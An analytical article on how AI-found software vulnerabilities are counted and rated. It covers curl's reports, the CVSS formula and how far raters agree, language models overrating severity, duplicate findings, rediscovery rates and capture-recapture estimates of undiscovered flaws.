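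The curl maintainers also raised the bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, because they were receiving so many reports that they had already stopped accepting them for all of July. They now treat more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. In May, *not a security issue* counted 16 categories in curl's list of exclusions, and the list now has 19. Stenberg argues that each CVE record creates work for security teams around the world, and that a record for a flaw nobody will ever trigger protects no one. He considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE rules allow appeals, and someone else would then have issued the CVE numbers.

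So the team might well have accepted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities in the spring. But the stricter standard probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If 43% of the scanner's reports had been ordinary bugs, there would have been about 19, so the stricter standard would have to account for the other 17, and Stenberg describes the change in standard as slight. Comparing the two scans is even less useful. The acceptance rate fell from one in five in May to one in nine in November, but a single different verdict in May would have changed that month's rate to zero or 40%.

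### How far curl's experience generalises

Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl. Its maintainers had used fuzzers and conventional code analysers for years, and other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the eight to ten months before the May scan. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, some people in the industry therefore attributed the result more to curl's strength than to the model's limits.

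curl still had vulnerabilities left to find. By 17 November, according to Stenberg, the project had confirmed 81 in 2026, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May. On 24 August he wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more. Within days the security company AISLE had sent curl 29 reports, and six CVE records followed (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Fort works for AISLE, which sells a competing scanner, but the CVE records come from curl itself.

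The scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings low severity and one medium, although its email had "45 security vulnerabilities" in the subject line. Most of the maintainers' disagreement with these ratings was about whether a minor problem was a very minor vulnerability or not a vulnerability at all, and they had just changed their own threshold for that. The November batch is therefore poor evidence about what happens when the scanner reports something serious.

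In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl, now called CVE-2026-92392, that affects people uploading a file to a malicious server. If the server interrupts the upload in a particular way, curl releases a block of memory but later uses it again, and by then the server may have filled it with its own data. In the worst case, the server can then run its own code on the user's machine. Curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was only the third flaw the team had rated high since 2021. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be extremely difficult and that a crash is much more likely. If a crash had been the worst possible outcome, the team would probably have called the flaw an ordinary bug.

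Other kinds of software can give very different results. In *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, the Swedish news site etn.se asked Stenberg why Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, 180 of them severe, and only one in curl. He said he didn't know enough to explain it. Firefox is much larger, and Mozilla may have run many more scans. A browser also runs code from every page its user visits, which gives attackers far more opportunities than curl does, so a larger share of a browser's bugs are likely to matter for security.

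The type of flaw also matters. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language, one that rules out errors such as buffer overflows, would have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities. Memory errors, which are easier to confirm, make up most of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard.

The 11% figure from curl is almost certainly too low for the 6,009 findings that outside firms have judged valid in Anthropic's main scan, because the firms have concentrated on findings that the model rated high or critical. Applying it would give about 670 vulnerabilities. The true share depends on the threat models of more than a thousand projects. Counting patches wouldn't reveal it, since maintainers fix ordinary bugs too.

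## How severity is rated and how far raters agree

People who agree that a bug is a vulnerability still have to rate how serious it is. The best-known counts include only flaws rated high or critical, so they depend on those ratings as much as on the bugs. Lowered ratings, rather than false alarms, account for most of the gap between the model's own count of severe open-source flaws in May and Anthropic's estimate of about 3,900.

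### The CVSS formula

Most raters use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST owns and manages. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions about a flaw, and nearly every answer has a fixed weight. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the weights.

| Question | Answers and weights |
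|---|---|
| Attack vector: where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85, a neighbouring network 0.62, on the machine itself 0.55, physically present 0.2 |
| Attack complexity: does the attack need special preparation or knowledge? | No (low) 0.77, yes (high) 0.44 |
| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, an ordinary account 0.62, an administrator's account 0.27 |
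| User interaction: must a victim do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| Scope: can the harm cross a security boundary? | No (unchanged) or yes (changed), which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability: how much of each is lost? | All 0.56, some 0.22, none 0 |

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) sets out the formula in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. When scope is unchanged, and C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability, it is:

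Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

Score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

A flaw with no impact scores zero. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

Suppose the badge program takes names from a public web page, and an overlong name lets a stranger run any command on the server. He needs no account and no help from a victim, and he can read, change or shut down everything:

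Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.873

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Score = 9.760, rounded up to 9.8 (critical)

Now suppose the same name can only crash the program. The stranger can repeat the crash as often as he likes, so the rater counts availability as wholly lost, but he learns nothing and changes nothing. Exploitability stays the same:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

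Score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5 (high)

Finally, suppose that the program reads names only from a file, and the receptionist has to open a booby-trapped one before it crashes. The attack now happens on her machine and needs her help:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835

Score = 3.595 + 1.835 = 5.430, rounded up to 5.5 (medium)

Because the formula gives all three types of impact the same weight, a flaw that lets a stranger read every record on the server, but not change anything, scores 7.5, the same as a flaw that crashes it. Few hospitals would consider the two equally severe.

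The specification also doesn't explain the constants. According to Mell and colleagues, CVSS's maintainers sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels by judgement in 2014 and 2015, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the sorting. The version for changed scope includes a term raised to the 15th power. To test the formula, Mell and colleagues asked 12 of the maintainers' experts to compare 66 common combinations of answers. The formula's scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by at most 0.40, from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined judgement. The formula therefore represents its makers' opinions well if the rater answers the eight questions correctly.

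### Reachability and the line at 7.0

The remote crash is only just high. If the rater changes any one of these answers by a single step, it becomes medium:

| Change to the remote crash | New score |
|---|---|
| The attacker must be on a neighbouring network | 6.5 |
| The attack needs special preparation | 5.9 |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 6.5 |
| A victim has to do something | 6.5 |
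| The service is only partly disrupted | 5.3 |

The score for a full takeover is much less sensitive. The first four changes lower it to between 8.1 and 8.8, which is still high. So a count of severe flaws depends heavily on how raters treat crashes, and most of the memory errors that AI models find are easier to turn into a crash than a takeover.

Flaws in libraries are particularly hard to rate because their severity depends on how the library is used. If a malformed picture crashes an image library, the flaw scores 5.5 when someone has to open the picture on a laptop. The same flaw scores 7.5 on a photo-sharing site that processes every upload automatically, and the library's maintainers may not know that the site exists. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the vendor's score as a rating of the "reasonable worst-case" attack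 on a system with no extra protection. This favours the higher score, though people can disagree about which worst case is reasonable.

Two flaws on Anthropic's dashboard suggest how fine these distinctions can be. One, in the database PostgreSQL, lets a stranger trigger endless recursion without logging in and is listed as high. The other, in dnsmasq, a small program that looks up internet addresses, lets a malformed reply hang the service and is listed as medium. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the dashboard doesn't show the scoring behind either rating.

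### What version 4 changes

Version 4 is meant to make some of these judgements easier. As Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, it splits attack complexity into two questions: whether the attacker must get past built-in defences, and whether the target must be in a particular state. Version 4 also distinguishes a victim who only visits a page from one who has to click through a warning. It replaces scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems, and it replaces the formula with a lookup table based on expert rankings.

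In the version 4.0 specification of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the basic score assumes the most severe values by default for current threats and the user's own environment. Users are supposed to adjust the score themselves.

That adjustment can make a large difference. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes a hypothetical example from the security company Tuskira, in which a critical flaw in the web server nginx appears to threaten all 1,200 of an organisation's installations. Only three have the affected feature, a vulnerable configuration, exposure to the public internet and no firewall in front of them. A vendor's score doesn't reflect these differences between installations, and neither does a count based on it. CVSS also doesn't predict whether anyone will exploit a flaw.

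### How consistently people score

Two people can score the same flaw with the same formula and get different results. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS in their work to score four flaws each from written descriptions. They chose kinds of flaws that experts argue about, so their results probably exaggerate the disagreement over ordinary ones.

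One of the flaws tested was in Adobe Acrobat, and an attacker could exploit it with a malicious PDF. About 60% of raters called this a local attack because the program opens a file on the user's machine, while the other 40% called it a network attack because the file usually arrives by email. Under the official guidance, it is a local attack. For scope, raters split close to 60–40 on every flaw tested, which suggests that their answers depended little on the flaw itself.

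Some disagreements don't affect the severity level. If a malicious file gives an attacker full control, the flaw scores 7.8 when the attack is rated as local and 8.8 when it is rated as a network attack, and both scores count as high. But people often chose a different level when they rated the same problem again. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the problems, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) had changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. Half of the problems in this second survey were borderline cases, such as a server that reveals its version number, but ratings of the two clear vulnerabilities changed at almost the same rate.

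Years of experience with CVSS didn't measurably help raters, but consulting the official documents while scoring did. About 30% of the participants had never read those documents. The typical assessment took five minutes.

Severity scores also differ between professional databases. Zhang and colleagues compared the NVD's scores with those of the numbering authorities and found that they differed in 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 records that both had scored.

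Zhang and colleagues provide only weak evidence that software makers acting as authorities rate their own flaws too low or too high. They report that, where the scores differ, vendors tend to rate flaws about 1.2 points higher than the NVD, but that figure comes from a regression and compares vendors with other kinds of authority. After adding the regression's starting value of about −1.5, vendors come out roughly 0.3 points below the NVD.

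Missing information better explains why raters disagree. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may assume the worst when a description leaves out important details. The software's maker may know that a standard setting blocks the attack, so each score can be reasonable given what the rater knew. For a 2019 flaw in runC, a tool for running containers, SUSE, Red Hat and the NVD gave three different sets of answers. Two analysts who had carried out the attack gave a fourth, because they had needed administrator powers inside the container. The formula turns these four sets of answers into scores from 7.5 to 8.6, all in the same severity band.

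Agreement seems to have improved recently. Before 2025, 48% of authorities typically differed from the NVD on at least one answer, and afterwards only 16% did. But flaws that only the authority scored count as agreement in this comparison, so if the NVD was scoring fewer flaws, agreement would appear to rise even if nobody's judgement had changed. The NVD no longer routinely adds a second score, so many future disagreements will be invisible.

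### Why curl refuses CVSS

The curl project stopped using CVSS and now rates each flaw at one of four severity levels by its own judgement. Stenberg (2025), in *CVSS is dead to us*, argues that the formula doesn't account for how few people a flaw affects and gives fairly high scores to flaws in almost anything that handles network traffic. Curl runs in billions of installations, so no single score could suit them all.

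Maintainers can't avoid a score by leaving it blank, because the US agency CISA adds scores to records that lack them. In late 2024 it gave 9.1, critical, to a curl flaw that the maintainers had rated low because it needed unusual circumstances. Stenberg asked for 5.3, a number he had managed to get from the calculator. Within ninety minutes CISA had changed the score to 3.4, without explanation. By then some security websites had reported a critical flaw in curl. Automated scanners also use such scores to determine when to alert their owners, and some companies' contracts require them to deal with these alerts within a set number of days.

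The Linux kernel's maintainers don't assign even a rough level, for similar reasons, and the security team for the programming language Go also leaves out CVSS scores. Their case against CVSS is strong when the maintainers know the code and the outside scorer doesn't. But a CVSS score comes with the eight answers used to calculate it, so anyone who disagrees with the score can see which answer they dispute. When maintainers rate a flaw only as "low", outsiders have to trust them or read the code. Most of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed considered CVSS inconsistent but still useful.

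### Testing the model's ratings

Language models tend to rate flaws too severely. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports from a bug bounty site, where the software's makers and the finders had agreed on scores. With the best instructions, the models chose the right level for just under half of the reports, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 39%. They overrated at least 45% of reports under every set of instructions. When the instructions included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

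One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files. The flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high. DeepSeek-R1's explanation, for instance, was that the attacker could go on to run commands and then read data. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high score, but a rater who gives a low score has to rule out every route to worse harm. Reports rarely contain enough information to do that.

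These were mostly older models working from other people's reports. Mythos Preview has the source code and can run the program, so its error rate could be very different. But its ratings still depend on guesses about how people use the software, and the published checks suggest that it also overrates severity.

Carlini and colleagues report that the experts who checked 198 reports in April chose the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. In the larger review Anthropic published on 22 May, only 69% of the confirmed findings (1,094 of 1,587) kept the high or critical rating the model had given them.

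April's figure covers agreement at every severity level, while May's covers only the top ratings. Lowering a flaw from critical to high also counts as a disagreement in April's figure but not in May's.

This difference could explain the gap only if the April sample had an unusual mix of severity ratings. Reviewers agreed with the ratings on 89% of the 198 reports and disagreed on about 22. For only 69% of severe ratings to survive, reviewers would have had to lower all 22 from severe to medium or low, and no more than about 71 of the 198 reports could have been rated severe initially (22 ÷ 71 = 31%). But the team was sending reviewers its highest-severity bugs. If all 198 were rated severe, at least 89% must have stayed severe.

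So the findings or the raters had probably changed. The April results came from a small team that concentrated on memory errors, which it knew well. By May the scan covered more than 1,000 projects, and it may have been harder to tell how an attacker would reach each flaw. Six outside firms did nearly all the May reviews, and some may have been stricter than the contractors who assessed the first 198.

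In a check like May's, reviewers would lower some of a model's severe ratings even if the model were unbiased. If a rater makes random errors, some of the flaws it rates as severe will be overrated, and a second rater will tend to lower those ratings. The flaws it has underrated are in the medium and low groups, which reviewers had barely examined. Some of the 31% may therefore be noise of the kind Wunder and colleagues found in people.

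It probably isn't all noise, because Tuskira's analysis of the same programme, as Help Net Security reports, also found that the model rated flaws more severely than maintainers did. The ratings matched exactly in "well over half" of cases and were nearly always within one level. That fits May's result better than April's 89%. But a one-level difference can take a high flaw out of a count of severe ones, so agreement within one level is a lenient test.

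The newest entries on Anthropic's dashboard could give a more flattering impression of the model's ratings. In the latest nine entries that show ratings, the model and the outside firm both rated the flaw high. But Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws when it reports to maintainers, and the dashboard's ledger shows ratings only after a report has gone out, so findings that a firm has downgraded may still be waiting to be reported.

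Garrity's more basic complaint is that the ledger gives ratings without the CVSS answers behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether everyone used the same method. Anthropic defines severity only as the assessor's "rating of impact", so it's unclear how much an attack's difficulty affects the rating. If Anthropic published the answers, readers could see whether reviewers lowered the 493 ratings because the attack was harder than the model estimated or because the damage was smaller.

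### When minor flaws combine

A rating can also be too low, because CVSS normally scores each flaw separately but attackers can combine several. Carlini and colleagues describe a remote crash that depended on two mistakes in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

When computers exchange data over the internet, they number the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but didn't check the start. That is usually harmless, because reporting bytes −5 to 10 as received has the same effect as reporting bytes 1 to 10.

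The other mistake was in how OpenBSD updated the list. If one report removed the only gap and also added a new one, the system would try to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and crash. Normally this couldn't happen, because the range would have to start both below the old gap and above the highest byte received so far. But OpenBSD's way of comparing two numbers fails when they are about two billion apart. OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could send a number that far away and satisfy both conditions.

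Someone rating the two mistakes separately could reasonably have scored both zero, judging one harmless and the other unreachable. Together they let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary internet connections, a flaw that scores 7.5.

Mythos Preview also combined four vulnerabilities into one web browser attack that escaped the protections of both the browser and the operating system. Attacks like this often need a small leak that reveals where the program keeps things in memory. A leak of a few addresses to someone who already has an account scores 3.3, which is rated low, but it may make a much more serious flaw usable.

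Raters also disagree about how much of an attack chain to include in a score. Feng and colleagues discuss a website flaw that let someone change an account's email address without entering the password. The bug bounty site scored it 8.1 because it included the account takeover that could follow. The NVD counted only the change of address and scored it 3.5.

Discarding every finding rated below high therefore misses some serious attacks. In May, nearly three-quarters of the model's findings were rated medium or low, and people had reviewed only about one in a hundred of those. How many could form part of a serious attack depends on what other bugs are in the same program. Defenders can break a chain by fixing any one of its bugs, but an attacker who finds another bug that does the same job can use the remaining ones again.

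## Duplicates and what counts as one flaw

The OpenBSD crash needed two programming mistakes, so it could be counted as two mistakes or one attack. Under the CVE Program's rules it counts as one vulnerability, because numbering authorities should treat conditions that only cause harm together as a single vulnerability. The browser attack that combined four vulnerabilities would normally get four CVE numbers, although it was also one attack.

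A count of flaws may be a count of crashes, underlying mistakes, fixes, CVE records or computers running the faulty program. These totals can differ a hundredfold for the same work.

### From crashes to causes

A scanner can crash a program thousands of times, so it sorts the crashes into groups before anyone looks at them. It usually does this by comparing stack traces. A stack trace lists the functions (named pieces of code) that the program was running when it crashed, with the most recently called first. The scanner groups together crashes that have the same functions at the top of their traces.

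Suppose the badge program has two missing length checks, one for the visitor's name and one for the visitor's employer. Both names go through the same copying function. The visitor's name can come from a web form or from a file that the receptionist imports. A scanner might then produce three kinds of crash:

| Crash | Newest function | Called by | Which was called by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copy text | Read visitor's name | Handle web form |
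| B | Copy text | Read visitor's name | Import file |
| C | Copy text | Read employer's name | Handle web form |

A tool that compares only the newest function puts all three crashes in one group, which merges two flaws. A tool that compares all three functions makes three groups, which splits the flaw in the visitor's name into two. Comparing two functions happens to give the right answer here, but it could be wrong in a program with one more layer of functions.

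Splitting gets worse when the program doesn't stop immediately. An overlong name may overwrite data the program doesn't use until later, so the same mistake could crash it while it prints a badge, saves the day's visitors or shuts down. The stack traces from those three crashes might have almost nothing in common. AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches memory errors, avoids this by halting the program at the bad copy. But it replaces the standard copying functions with its own versions, so unrelated overflows can all appear to happen in the same few lines of the sanitizer's code.

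A finding on Anthropic's dashboard may be an example. It is in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and its title gives only the type of error and a line number from the sanitizer's code rather than FreeRDP's. The finding has two CVE numbers, perhaps because one group of crashes came from two flaws, or perhaps because two authorities numbered the same flaw. A FreeBSD finding with two CVE numbers is easier to explain, since its title names two different memory errors. Altogether, the dashboard's 95 public CVE records belong to 91 findings.

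Reading the code is a better way to tell whether two crashes have the same cause, and a language model can do some of that work. For the February count of 500 flaws, Carlini and colleagues had Claude remove duplicate crashes before people checked the rest. Flaws that cause no crash leave no stack trace, so a person or a model has to compare their descriptions. Anthropic counts each distinct crash or hypothesis as a candidate, so several candidates can easily come from one mistake.

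### Fixes, records and copies

The main test in the CVE rules is whether developers can fix two flaws independently. If they can, the authority should give each flaw its own number. In the badge program, a new check on the visitor's name would leave the employer's name vulnerable, which suggests two flaws. But a single check inside the copying function would fix both, which suggests one. The rules leave such cases to the authority's judgement. If it can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, it should issue one number.

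When several products contain the same faulty code, authorities must not issue more than one CVE number for it. If two companies made the same mistake separately, each product should get its own number. An authority that doesn't know whether the products share code should issue separate numbers, which raises the count of CVE records, whereas uncertainty about fixes lowers it.

One CVE number can cover the same flaw in many software packages. Help Net Security, reporting the analysis by Tuskira, writes that one flaw in ImageMagick, a program that many websites use to process pictures, can spread to 18 or more downstream packages, the versions that other projects and Linux distributors build from the original code. The packages share one CVE number because they share the code, but each distributor still has to release an update, and every organisation that uses one of the packages has to find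 and update its own copies.

An administrator cares more about how many vulnerable machines an attacker can reach. That number can be far higher than the number of flaws, or far lower than the number of installations, as in Tuskira's nginx example.

### Three records for 271 fixes

Separate numbers for separately fixable flaws are recommended but not required, and Mozilla generally doesn't assign them to bugs that its own staff report. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the company groups these bugs into "rollup" records. Firefox 150 had three rollups, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. Mozilla found 271 of these bugs with Mythos Preview, and the other 45 came from fuzzing, manual inspection and other models.

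The 271 fixes therefore produced only three CVE records, which also cover bugs found by other people and tools. Mozilla publishes these rollups voluntarily, and some browser makers issue no CVE numbers for bugs they find themselves.

In the Firefox 150 advisory, Mozilla (2026) sorts the bugs in its three rollups by which versions they affect, not by what caused them. One rollup covers bugs in the main version only, while the other two cover bugs that were also in older versions Mozilla still supports. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-6785*, a copy of one of these records, links to 154 bug reports. Mozilla's own explanation assigns 55 bugs to that CVE number and 154 to another, so it may have swapped two labels, but a swap would not change the total.

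All 154 bugs share one CVSS score, 8.1, which is high. Mozilla had rated the 271 bugs individually, and only 180 were high, while 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Nobody could work out that breakdown from the CVE records.

The advisory's other 40 records each describe a single flaw and name its finder. Three credit Anthropic's researchers, for bugs they had sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. A search of the advisory for Anthropic's name would therefore find three flaws, none of them among the 271. The number of records can also change after publication. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* counted 41 records in the advisory, which now has 43.

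### When several people find the same flaw

Sometimes two parties find the same flaw independently, which researchers call rediscovery. Heartbleed, for example, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014.

AI tools seem to have made duplicate reports more common. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the kernel's security mailing list had become almost unmanageable. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes him on the "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools." He has also argued that private lists make the problem worse because reporters can't see what others have already sent. This is one of his reasons for not treating AI-found bugs as secrets.

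The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have noticed the same pattern. Their release notes, quoted in Hackaday (2026), describe "a number of cases" in which an AI tool identified a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. The developers have decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, because a flaw that one person has found may not stay private for long.

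Neither Torvalds nor the OpenSSH team gave a duplicate rate. *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), from the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, gives an ambiguous figure. Its author, who triages reports for Node.js, receives 20 to 40 a week, nearly all written by AI, and adds that "we usually receive 3-5 duplicates" on top. The newsletter doesn't make clear whether this means three to five a week, which would make duplicates roughly 7% to 20% of the reports, or three to five for each original report, which would make them at least 75%.

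Researchers had tried to measure rediscovery long before these complaints. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, searched the bug records of four pieces of software for flaws that a second party had reported before the fix became public. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws with no public patch and checked how many of those flaws other people later disclosed.

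| Flaws studied | Share that someone else found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009 to 2017 | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) | Herr and colleagues |
| Firefox | 14% | Herr and colleagues |
| Android, July 2015 to November 2016 | 21.9% (77 of 352) | Herr and colleagues |
| OpenSSL | 2 of 57 | Herr and colleagues |
| Private collection, within 90 days | 0.87% (median) | Ablon and Bogart |
| Private collection, within a year | 5.76% (median) | Ablon and Bogart |
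| Private collection, over 14 years | 40% | Ablon and Bogart |

The measured rediscovery rate depends heavily on the length of time studied, and both methods miss some rediscoveries. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a fix is public, so Herr and colleagues could only observe a short period. Over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report. Ablon and Bogart could not detect an attacker who found one of the flaws and kept it secret, so their 5.76% is better read as the share of flaws that became public within a year than as the chance that anyone else knew about a flaw.

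Herr and colleagues also measured the share of flaws that were rediscovered, while maintainers notice the share of reports that are duplicates. Suppose a project has ten known flaws, each reported once, and people then report one of them ten more times. The rediscovery rate is 10%, because one flaw in ten has a duplicate, but half of the maintainer's 20 reports are duplicates. So a mailing list full of repeats is consistent with the rates from 2017.

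More searching also produces more rediscovery, even if the tools are dissimilar. If each person who examines a program has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that someone else will find it is 5% with one other person looking and 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, with 20 others. AI has brought in many new searchers, and a lot of them give similar instructions to the same few models, which should raise the overlap further.

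Rediscovery has therefore likely increased since 2017, but it is hard to say by how much. In the test of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, 11 of 97 findings were duplicates, which is close to the old rate for Chrome. But those 11 include cases where the scanner reported the same flaw twice, which isn't rediscovery.

### The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger

These two kinds of duplicate are easy to confuse. For the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues relied on the label "duplicate" in Chrome's bug database. Many of those duplicates came from a single source, either a person who had reported a bug twice or ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system, which had filed the same bug more than once. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged that the paper contained mistakes. After checking the records by hand, the team lowered its rates for Chrome and Firefox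 by about three percentage points.

VulnCheck appears to have misread Anthropic's ledger of hashes in much the same way. In September 2026, Garrity counted two entries marked as duplicates. By November the number was 1,670 in VulnCheck's table and 1,654 in its text. Garrity saw the increase as confirming his September warning that the longer Anthropic holds its findings, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaws first.

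But in the ledger, a "duplicate" is a finding for which Anthropic published a hash before discovering that it was "the same bug as another of our findings". If the flaw was already known, Anthropic withdraws the entry or records a separate verdict on the finding's own page. In its notes on the November update, the company says many findings it had reported to maintainers were duplicates of its other findings, so it marked them and stopped counting them.

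The numbers also fit Anthropic's explanation better. A company tidying its records can relabel more than 1,600 entries at once. VulnCheck's reading requires that, within about two months, either outsiders found more than 1,600 flaws before Anthropic did, or Anthropic noticed that they had. Withdrawn entries, where many such cases belong, rose by only 174 over the same period, from 245 to 419.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because unrevealed duplicates, like unrevealed withdrawals, show little more than a hash. Still, Anthropic had little to gain from inventing duplicates, because relabelling findings as duplicates reduced its own totals for findings reported to maintainers and acknowledged by them.

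But Anthropic's explanation means that the company sent many maintainers the same bug more than once, when they were already complaining about repeated reports from different people. It also means that 22.5% of the ledger's 7,349 entries repeat another entry. The duplicate rate among candidates outside the ledger could be higher, since few people have looked at them.

Duplicates at that rate would cut Anthropic's May estimate of nearly 3,900 severe flaws to about 3,000. This adjustment is rough because the ledger includes findings from several models, and a newer model may well find flaws that an older one already reported.

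Garrity is right that other people sometimes find a flaw before Anthropic does. In his June review of the ledger, he gave the example of a flaw that the security company AISLE had found and provided a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. By September he had identified 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before they heard from Anthropic. If all 18 were among the 202 fixed findings the ledger then listed, they made up about 9%, similar to rediscovery rates from before AI. Some of the 18 may not be rediscoveries, because developers can remove a flaw by accident when they rewrite the surrounding code.

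Published credits can leave it unclear who found a flaw. Anthropic's dashboard lists CVE-2026-6772, a memory error in Mozilla's encryption library, as one of its findings. Mozilla's advisory credits a reporter without mentioning a link to Anthropic. That person may have found the flaw independently, or may work for one of the outside firms that send reports on Anthropic's behalf.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

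The overlap between the flaws two finders report can give a rough estimate of how many flaws a program contains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then see how many fish in a second catch have tags.

Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a program and another finds 50, with 15 flaws found by both. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If the teams searched independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the second team should also have found about a quarter of all the flaws in the program. Since it found 50, the program should have about 200.

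In general, if the teams find A and B flaws and the program contains N, the second team's share of the first team's flaws should equal its share of the whole:

overlap ÷ A = B ÷ N

N = (A × B) ÷ overlap

N = (60 × 50) ÷ 15 = 200

Between them, the teams have found 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different flaws, which leaves about 105 that neither has found.

This estimate is far too low if both teams use similar models. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, but the models can detect only 100 of them. The other 100 might depend on something outside the code, such as who is supposed to have access to a file. The first team finds 60 of the 100 detectable flaws and the second finds 50. If their searches are otherwise independent, the teams should have 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 flaws in common. The formula then gives (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100, which leaves out every flaw the models can't detect.

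Similar instructions make the bias worse. If both teams tell the same model to start with the same files, they might share 45 flaws, and the estimate drops to 67. If all 50 of the second team's flaws are also on the first team's list, the estimate is 60, which suggests that no flaws remain undiscovered when in fact 140 do.

Very different methods produce the opposite error. Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap in their study was small partly because people looking for flaws to exploit use different techniques from people looking for flaws to publish. Fuzzing, for instance, often finds different flaws than a person reading code does. If the teams in the example shared only five flaws for this reason, the formula would give 600.

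The estimate also depends on recognising duplicates correctly. If the teams share 15 flaws but describe five of them so differently that nobody notices the match, the apparent overlap is 10 and the estimate rises from 200 to 300. Chance alone could plausibly make a difference of that size. False alarms on either list would also raise the estimate, because they add to the number of findings but are unlikely to match anything on the other list.

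Agreement between two tools can be just as misleading when both find nothing as when both find the same flaws. For example, AISLE's six CVE records for curl came just after Mythos and Codex Security had both found nothing.

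## Better detection or cheaper search

A scanner may find more flaws than an older one because it has a better model, or because its owner ran it more times on more code. The published counts don't separate these causes. A better model may find flaws that nobody could find before, while a bigger budget only speeds up the discovery of flaws that could already be found.

### A simple model of the yield

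Suppose each run of a scanner has a chance p of finding a particular flaw. The chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one run finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for every flaw in the code gives the number of different flaws the scanner should find:

Yield = sum, over all flaws in the code, of [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, apply the same formula to fuzzers. A larger yield can come from four places:

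| Cause | Effect on the formula | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| More code scanned | The sum covers more flaws | Same model and runs per file, with the new files counted separately |
| More runs per file | n rises | Same model and code, more runs |
| Cheaper runs | n rises for the same money | Same model, code and budget, at the old and new prices |
| A better model | p rises, sometimes from zero | Different models, same code and number of runs |

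Without such comparisons, the causes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a program has 40 flaws. On each run, a scanner has a 10% chance of finding each of the first ten, 1% for each of the next ten, 0.1% for each of the ten after that and 0.01% for each of the last ten. It should find about 17 flaws in 100 runs and about 27 in 1,000. A new model with ten times the chance of finding each flaw would also find about 27 in 100 runs. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether it came from a better model or ten times as many runs.

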